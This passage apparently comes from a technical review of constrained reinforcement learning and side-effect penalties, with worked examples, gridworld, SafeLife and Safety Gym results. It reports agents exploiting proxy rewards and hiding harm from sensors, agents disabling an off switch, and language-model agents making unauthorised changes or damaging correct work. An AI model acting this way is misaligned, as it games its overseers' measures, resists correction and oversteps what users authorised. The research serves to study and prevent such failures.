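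The duality gap can be nonzero when a neural network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by an amount that grows with the error in representing a policy, and that error matters more when the discount factor is close to 1. They caution that many networks output only an average action and a spread, so they can't represent, for example, a policy that makes one sharp left turn for every three sharp right turns. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a nonzero gap when a policy must meet its limit under a range of possible environments.

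Even when a single fixed penalty would work, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 of the runs reached the target. A finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that worked, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires a full training run.

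A penalty also becomes outdated when the rewards change. If the fast route becomes worth 20 points, the break-even penalty rises from 1 to 3.5, and a penalty of 2 that used to prevent scuffs no longer does. The limit of one scuff per trip still means the same thing. Ramirez and colleagues add that limits help with accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit. Raising the limit is also a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

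### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

In the post, Szepesvári asks whether constraints contradict Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a single summed reward can represent any goal. He concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the task has no such constraints. He calls the belief that the right penalty weight turns a constrained task into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy".

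Szepesvári compares the tie at the right penalty weight to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Alice's only safe choice is to play each move a third of the time too. Similarly, all mixtures of the two routes tie at a penalty weight of 1, but only the one-in-four mixture keeps the weight at 1.

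Constrained tasks also differ from ordinary ones in that they don't always have a policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose half the robot's trips are in a second building where it never scuffs anything. The average budget now lets it take the fast route on half its trips in the first building, instead of a quarter. So the best policy in one building depends on how often the robot works in the other. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only best policy under a limit on averages can violate the principle behind the Bellman equation. Limits on each individual run don't have this problem.

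Later work, including Bowling and colleagues' result on goals with a constraint, supports the negative part of Szepesvári's verdict. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows that a fixed reward that depends only on state and action can't express a class of goals that includes constrained tasks. An adaptive multiplier avoids this obstacle because it changes the reward during training.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends, as in the earlier dispute, on what the state includes. If the state records how many scuffs the robot has made on the current trip, an ordinary reward can enforce a limit on that trip. An average limit covers many trips, so the state must carry information from one trip to the next, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' Lagrange multipliers do. Szepesvári also points out, in Sutton's favour, that constrained training repeatedly uses methods built for a single reward, so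 research on the simpler problem remains useful.

### Limits on average, in the tail and in every episode

The robot with an average budget of one scuff makes four on some trips and none on the rest. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a starker example with a budget of 25. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 averages 10, well within the budget, though those 10 episodes each reach four times the limit. The ordinary multiplier update can't correct this, because it responds only to the average.

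A designer can limit the bad episodes directly. A chance limit caps the share of episodes that exceed the budget. A tail limit caps the average cost of the worst few per cent, known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the CVaR for the worst 10 percent is 100. A hard limit applies to every episode. For the delivery robot, these limits give quite different policies:

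| Limit | Trips by the fast route | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 scuff | 25% | 7.0 |
| At most 10% of trips with more than 1 scuff | 10% | 6.4 |
| Average of at most 1 scuff in the worst 10% of trips | 2.5% | 6.1 |
| Never more than 1 scuff | 0% | 6.0 |

A hard limit doesn't always lower the return compared with an average limit. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent gains one point and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops when it goes right. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, it goes left five times and then right. Under an average limit of 5, the paper's best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 points, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and more than 10 in about 13 percent. The agent has to keep count of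 the damage to follow the first policy.

Which limit to use depends on the harm:

- Average limits suit harms that add up slowly and that someone can repair or pay for, such as scuffs, wear or energy use.
- Chance limits suit an event that is about equally bad whenever it happens, such as an electric car running out of charge on the road.
- Tail limits suit losses that are tolerable when small and ruinous when large. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of investment losses and of shops running out of stock during rare surges in demand.
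- Hard limits on an episode's total suit a fixed supply or tolerance, such as fuel or a patient's total exposure to radiation.
- Hard limits on every step suit harms that a single action can cause. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, associate these with planetary exploration and medical treatment, and mention a version for driving in which the limit changes along the road.

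A hard limit on fatal crashes would keep a car parked, like the taxi in the earlier section. A designer can instead put hard limits on things the car controls, such as its speed and its distance from pedestrians, and set a very low limit on the chance of a fatal crash.

Chance limits are difficult to train on directly, so designers often use a stricter average limit instead. The chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is never higher than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Capping that number at 0.001 therefore caps the chance at one in 1,000. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two limits are not equivalent. A robot that enters an unsafe area once in 1,000 episodes and stays for 50 steps meets the chance limit, but it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, which is 50 times the average limit.

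*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises only episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. In its example, the limit is 4, and the agent can earn 8 points at a cost of 5 or 3 points at a cost of 3. An ordinary multiplier also penalises the safe option's permitted cost, so the safe option scores higher only when the multiplier exceeds 2.5. If only the episode over the limit is penalised, for its full cost of 5, any multiplier above 1 is enough.

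Discounting weakens a limit on total cost just as it weakens a late penalty, so an agent can stay within a discounted budget by postponing the damage. Tetteh and Fleming score finished policies on undiscounted totals, although the training methods they tested estimate discounted ones. They also found that some tasks offer few episodes that are both safe and productive. In those cases, a stricter limit mostly made the agent stop doing the task. A later section covers those experiments.

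### Costs are proxies too

The main objection to constraints is that the cost is also a proxy. Suppose the robot's scuff sensor covers only its left side, and a third route earns 10 points but scuffs the wall four times on the robot's right side. The measured cost is zero, so the best policy takes this route every time. The multiplier falls to zero and the training records show perfect compliance, while the robot makes four times as many marks as the budget allows. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to costs as well as rewards, so almost any imperfect cost will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

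When a constraint's multiplier is above zero, it also gives the agent a reason to hide harm, as any penalty does. Ramirez and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they consider a penalty more natural for a proxy with no clear threshold.

A cost doesn't have to be specified as accurately as a reward. Training pushes the reward as high as it can, so errors at the extremes matter. It only has to push the cost below the budget, and once the policy is comfortably within the budget, the weight on the cost falls to zero. Overestimating the cost is also safe. If the measured cost is never lower than the real harm, any policy that keeps the measured cost within the budget also keeps the real harm within it. A designer can therefore overcount on purpose, for instance by counting every approach within five centimetres of a wall as a scuff, which slows the robot somewhat but protects the walls.

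This reply works only for harms the designer has thought of, as the cleaning robot shows. Osei gave it a cost of 1 for each rug laid over dirt and 1 for still carrying a load when the episode ended. Each load the robot deals with raises the sensor's count by one, and it ends up under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. So in every episode

rise in sensor count = loads delivered + cost.

Here the cost exactly measures the gap between proxy and true reward. If the designer capped the cost at 1 per episode, deliveries could fall at most one short of the rise in the count. Osei proved this but trained the robot with a fixed penalty of 2 instead of a cap. The robot laid no rugs and delivered two loads, but finished the episode carrying a third.

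Osei could write an exact cost because the environment allowed only two ways to cheat, both known. If the robot could also push dirt under the bin, the sensor count would rise with no delivery and no cost, and the guarantee would fail. A limit on drift from a reference policy can restrict tricks that nobody has listed, but it also restricts good behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

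## Experiments in simulated worlds: penalties that grow with side effects

An impact penalty is another way to discourage harms that nobody has listed. It takes away more reward the more the agent's surroundings differ from a baseline, a state of the world that the designer treats as acceptable. The agent can do things that no reference policy would do, as long as it leaves its surroundings much as they would otherwise have been. Researchers have tested impact penalties mainly in small simulated worlds, where they can grade the agent on a hidden score that includes side effects.

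### Baseline, deviation and multiplier

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the penalty into parts that a designer can choose independently. The reward for each step becomes

r − λ × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and λ is the multiplier. With a suitable λ, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the omelette earns more than the penalty takes away.

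There are three common baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The agent then loses reward for every change, including changes that other people make, so it may try to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Other people's changes no longer count against the agent, but the intended results of its own work do. It may therefore collect its reward and then undo the work, which they call offsetting.
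- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty is calculated, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. To catch this, the designer simulates what would happen with and without the action if the robot did nothing afterwards, and compares the two futures.

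### Working through a box in a corner

Unreachability is a simple measure of deviation. Without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state and 0 if it can. It has the same defect as a flat penalty per episode, since the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

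The sum runs over all N states x of the world, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. Without discounting or chance, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

A robot in a three-by-three room can push a box, which starts in the middle, by walking into it. The box can be on any of nine squares and the robot on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states, all reachable from the start. If the robot pushes the box against the middle of a wall, it can't get behind the box to push it back, but it can still slide it into either corner along that wall. That leaves three positions for the box and 24 reachable states. Once the box is in a corner, the robot can't move it, so only eight states remain reachable, one for each position of the robot.

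| Where the box ends up | States within reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 24 | 1 | 48/72 = 0.67 |
| Corner | 8 | 1 | 64/72 = 0.89 |

Suppose the robot earns 50 points for a job that requires clearing the middle square, and loses 1 point per move. The job takes six moves if the robot leaves the box against a wall and four if it leaves the box in a corner. If the penalty applies once, at the end, the robot scores 44 − 0.67λ for using the wall and 46 − 0.89λ for using the corner. It chooses the wall when λ is between 9 and 66, and doesn't do the job when λ is higher. With the unreachability penalty, both options lose λ, so the corner is 2 points better whatever λ is, and the robot does nothing when λ is above 46.

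### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how much it could earn from each. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest return available from auxiliary reward i after action a in state s, and Q_i(s, ∅) the same after doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward becomes

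R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose three auxiliary rewards offer returns of 10, 8 and 6 if the robot waits, and 0, 8 and 9 if it pushes the box. The differences are 10, 0 and 3, which add up to 13. Dividing by 24, the total for waiting, gives a penalty of 0.54λ.

Turner and colleagues named the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. They reasoned that breaking factory equipment makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer intends. If the agent avoids this damage, the designer can correct a mistake in the reward while the equipment still works.

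The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain.

Dividing the penalty by the total for waiting also makes it easier to choose λ. In most of the test worlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. After that it can earn no auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. If λ is above 1, the penalty is larger than the reward, and the agent never finishes.

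### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to expose particular faults in side-effect penalties. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and the robot can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the robot to take the sushi off the belt. In another, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline, several penalties led it to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Relative reachability avoided this when it ignored travel time and counted only losses of reachability, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

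Their box test used a room larger than three by three, and the results matched the arithmetic. Unreachability failed with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score. Both of these measures also passed the sushi and vase tests when paired with the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran similar tests, changing one part of AUP at a time. The full version uses the stepwise baseline, counts both gains and losses, and simulates nine steps ahead.

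| Version | Avoids trapping a crate | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the vase rescued | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
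| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent with no penalty left the vase and the pallet alone, so the penalty itself caused the harm in those two tests. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses in these experiments. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and way of counting.

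The two groups got different results for the off switch with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with any such penalty left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues found that the AUP agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried multipliers up to 300, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 for their comparison. This difference in multipliers may explain the disagreement, although the penalties are on different scales.

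All these tests gave the designer advantages that are rare outside a simulation. Full AUP planned with a perfect model of its world. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight multipliers for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. Exact relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, which is impractical in worlds much larger than a small grid. AUP needs only one set of estimates per auxiliary reward, and five random rewards were enough in the crate test.

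### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test. SafeLife adapts Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a marked square and 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn nothing and represent everything the designer forgot to include in the reward. Some levels also have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

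Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running the board for 1,000 steps after the episode ends. They do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, then calculate how much the average pattern of cells differs between the two. They advise against training on this score, since an agent could learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

Agents trained with no penalty became 30 to 50 percent less destructive early on, as they learned to focus on the task. After that they became more efficient but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then subtracted λ from the reward for each cell that the agent's surroundings lost or gained relative to the starting state, and gave it back if the cell returned to its original value. On still boards, λ = 1 seemed the best compromise, although the agents did a lot of damage even then, and with larger values they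 tended to do nothing. On boards with spawners, the random yellow cells produced large penalties that masked the reward. When an area was empty except for spawners, an agent would destroy them to stop new patterns from appearing, which is another example of the sushi problem.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report hosted by a company that makes software for tracking experiments, describes what happened across a range of multipliers. The overall score was

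75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

so an agent that did nothing for all 1,000 steps scored 0. When the task was to create patterns on boards with spawners, agents got moderately high reward or few side effects, but never both. Every one of them scored below 0.

Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well above 0. Small multipliers made little difference to reward or safety. Reward fell sharply at a λ of about 0.35, but side effects dropped to nearly zero only at higher values. Between these points, the agents were bad at the task and still unsafe, so no multiplier gave a good compromise. In a third task, agents had to reach an exit by crossing either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that quickly repaired themselves. They did not reliably learn to choose the yellow side at any multiplier.

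Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had better results with AUP. They let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning to raise it, and then trained on the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

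| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns, still board | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, crowded still board | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, board with spawners | 111% | 39% |

They also tested a starting-state penalty. It reduced side effects on the still boards, though the agent usually earned less reward. On boards with spawners, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

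Wainwright and Eckersley suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of the best possible policy but not of the policies that training finds. A penalty can't raise the maximum task reward, but it can help an agent get closer to that maximum than it otherwise would. They suggested that the AUP penalty may have worked like reward shaping, which would be surprising because its auxiliary reward has nothing to do with the task.

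These results may be consistent with the sweep in which every pattern-creating agent scored below 0. That sweep compared agents with doing nothing, while Turner and colleagues compared theirs with an unpenalised agent that did a great deal of damage. An agent could cause 39 percent of that damage and still be worse than no agent. Turner and colleagues also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight per run, and side effects tended to rise when they used more levels. Their results were also sensitive to the multiplier, which they normally raised to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

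*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal differently, to train a separate safety agent that is meant to work across tasks.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a larger change isn't necessarily more harmful. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward in proportion to the mass of its waste. If one reaction releases two tonnes of poison and another releases five tonnes of oxygen, the system loses less reward for releasing the poison. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one risks a toxic release. The penalty also discourages useful side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost.

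The penalty is therefore proportional to harm only where larger changes are usually worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary rewards from related tasks. An agent that had already learned to handle vases and keep a floor clean would lose reward for anything that made those tasks harder, so its designers would not have to list every way to break a vase. Lindner and colleagues accept that such values could distinguish good changes from bad ones, but somebody still has to specify them correctly, which impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

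Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent compared with this baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that such an agent might let go of the wheel because that counts as having no impact. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but the designer then has to work out a safe default for each task.

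The stepwise baseline also removes a kind of offsetting that people want. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the robot has no reason to close it. Krakovna and others later proposed allowing all offsetting but continuing to reward the agent while the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no finished state and that an agent with continuing rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from all other effects, which it may undo. So far this approach covers only tasks with a definite goal.

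In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. A robot that walks across a room may alter next month's weather, so a penalty calculated from an accurate simulation would be large. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, rather than two exact futures. SafeLife's scoring does something similar by averaging over 1,000 states, but this requires a full simulation, and Wainwright and Eckersley use the scoring only to grade agents.

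The multiplier λ must also be chosen. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from doing nothing to being unsafe. The sweep on pattern removal supports this concern, since the agents went from one failure to the other with no good behavior in between.

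### Side effects of language-model agents

There is little published work on training language-model agents with impact penalties. The closest recent research controls the actions of an already trained model or measures the damage the model does.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to choose among a model's possible actions and adjust the multiplier automatically. Several smaller models score each action, and the penalty is

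Σ|q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from one of these overseers and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest value to the main model after subtracting λ times the penalty. As in training with a constraint, λ rises after harm and otherwise falls slightly. Under their assumptions, the long-run rate of harm ends up no higher than a target the designer sets.

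They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, a model with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10 percent, the rate was 10.9 percent and the reward 49.0. With a target of 15 percent, the rate was 12.7 percent and the reward 55.5, about the same as with no penalty. Always taking the default action gave no violations and a reward of 35.0.

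However, the model that played the game also identified the violations, in separate calls, from a list of 13 kinds of wrongdoing. The default action was the one with the fewest violations. The experiment therefore shows that the multiplier can adjust automatically when someone has already listed the harms. Overman and Bayati also warn that a limit on the long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

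*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks an agent's tool calls when their effects would be hard to reverse. This simple filter resembles using unreachability as a constraint.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often language-model agents damage correct work when they are accused of mistakes in it. In the worst case, the accusation led them to damage the work in 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was correct.

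*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as a side effect. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series might cancel the whole series. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1 percent.

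Listing what an agent may change is feasible for a short office task and avoids the need to predict every harm. But the count gives an unnecessary internal comment the same weight as an email to the wrong customer, so it would make a poor proportional penalty as it stands. The paper separately reports that 7.6 percent of runs had unauthorised effects visible outside the organisation. In a smaller test on 115 tasks, instructions to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

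## Experiments in simulated worlds: wrong weights, fixed penalties and constraints

In the side-effect experiments, the reward described the task correctly but left out everything else. A reward can also misdescribe the task itself. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of increasing capability on them. They scored each agent on a true reward that it had never received in training.

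In the traffic task, an agent controls a few of the cars on a crowded highway, and a model of human drivers controls the rest. In the pandemic task, an agent sets social-distancing rules for a population based on data from Austin, Texas. A third agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sorted the faults in their proxies into three kinds:

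- Wrong weights: the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. For example, it may penalise hard acceleration too lightly compared with long commutes.
- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else in place of the goal, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

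The table shows what happened as they enlarged the neural networks.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
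| Pandemic | Illness penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement penalised too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept and the only one with the wrong scope. Wrong weights look like the milder fault, but nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rate. The harm must also depend on how wrong the weights are, and it depends on how long the agent trains. In Riverraid, larger networks didn't lower the true reward when movement had the wrong weight, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

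### What more capable agents did

The clearest failure came when the traffic agent had to merge a car onto the highway and its proxy reward was average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly, but large networks stopped it on the ramp. For example, if ten cars drive at 28 metres per second while the eleventh merges at 25, the average is 27.7. If the eleventh stays parked and the others can drive at 31, the average rises to 28.2, even though the parked car never gets onto the highway.

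Some of the other failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This is a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they see many infections. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. In the diabetes experiment described earlier, Laidlaw and colleagues instead treated health as the true reward.

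Finer control over acceleration also made the traffic agent more capable, but its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. Greater capability did help in Riverraid, where one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game. Some agents also earned a high proxy reward by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

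In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. A developer who tested only smaller networks and extended the trend would have missed the problem. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have given much warning either, because in most cases it was clearly positive, even for agents that were already exploiting the proxy.

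Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the pandemic task, one detector scored 88 percent and another scored 45 percent. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests.

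In later experiments, researchers have tried to prevent such failures during training. Laidlaw and colleagues recovered most of the true reward in the diabetes simulation by limiting the states and actions a policy visits. A 2026 method, described at the end of this section, instead screens what the agent learns from.

### Fixed and adjusted penalties

Constraints are supposed to spare the designer from choosing a weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first general-purpose method for training neural networks that included a guarantee about costs throughout training. At each update, the method (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit.

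The guarantee is that the true cost exceeds the limit by no more than

√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest KL divergence allowed in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing in this example. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well CPO keeps to a limit.

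In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) compared fixed penalties with a multiplier that is adjusted during training. Six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping their average torque below 25 percent to protect their motors. The table gives torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
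| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 15.2%; 1,032 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94 | 32.8%; 17 | 24.0%; 73 |
| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 15.7%; 866 | 26.0%; 1,139 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 25.2%; 592 |

The same fixed penalty eliminated the HalfCheetah's reward and left the Humanoid and the Swimmer over the limit. The adjusted penalty brought all six robots under the limit or at most two percentage points over it.

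On Walker2d, however, the adjusted penalty reduced the robot's reward by more than four-fifths. This robot met the limit with no penalty at all, so the right multiplier was zero. Perhaps its torque was too high early in training, and it settled into a poor gait before the multiplier came down again. Tessler and colleagues also tried only three fixed penalties, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and some value in the wide gap between the first two might have suited the HalfCheetah.

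ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with a different implementation and got a comparable result for the adjusted penalty. The results for fixed penalties differed. In the original, a penalty of 0.1 left the robot with no reward, but in the repeat, a penalty of 1 still allowed a reward of about 1,500 and a torque of 39 percent. The repeat also needed a multiplier that changed faster than the policy, which violates an assumption in Tessler and colleagues' proof. Szepesvári had recommended a faster multiplier for other reasons.

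### What it costs to meet a limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests in which a robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box without entering hazards or touching fragile objects. The layout changes every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that a designer can't work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training, and that even a penalty that makes the finished policy safe doesn't account for harm done during training.

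The experiments allowed 25 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO are two standard training algorithms. The figures are averages over 18 environments, relative to PPO without a constraint.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adjusted multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, adjusted multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
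| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Adjusted multipliers removed nearly all the excess cost but also at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but more than half of the excess cost remained. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who also worked on the 2017 paper, note that this contradicts the earlier results. They blame errors in CPO's estimates and infer that the new environments are harder.

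Results differed widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With an adjusted multiplier, TRPO kept 57 percent of the return on the simplest robot and 5 percent on a four-legged one, which could learn to walk or to be safe but not both. Some loss is unavoidable, since the unconstrained agents earned part of their return by taking unsafe shortcuts. The benchmark included no fixed penalties, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen one would have done better.

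Many later methods try to lose less return. In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed IP3O, which pays the agent a small bonus for staying inside the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty before weighting is

x when x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x < 0.

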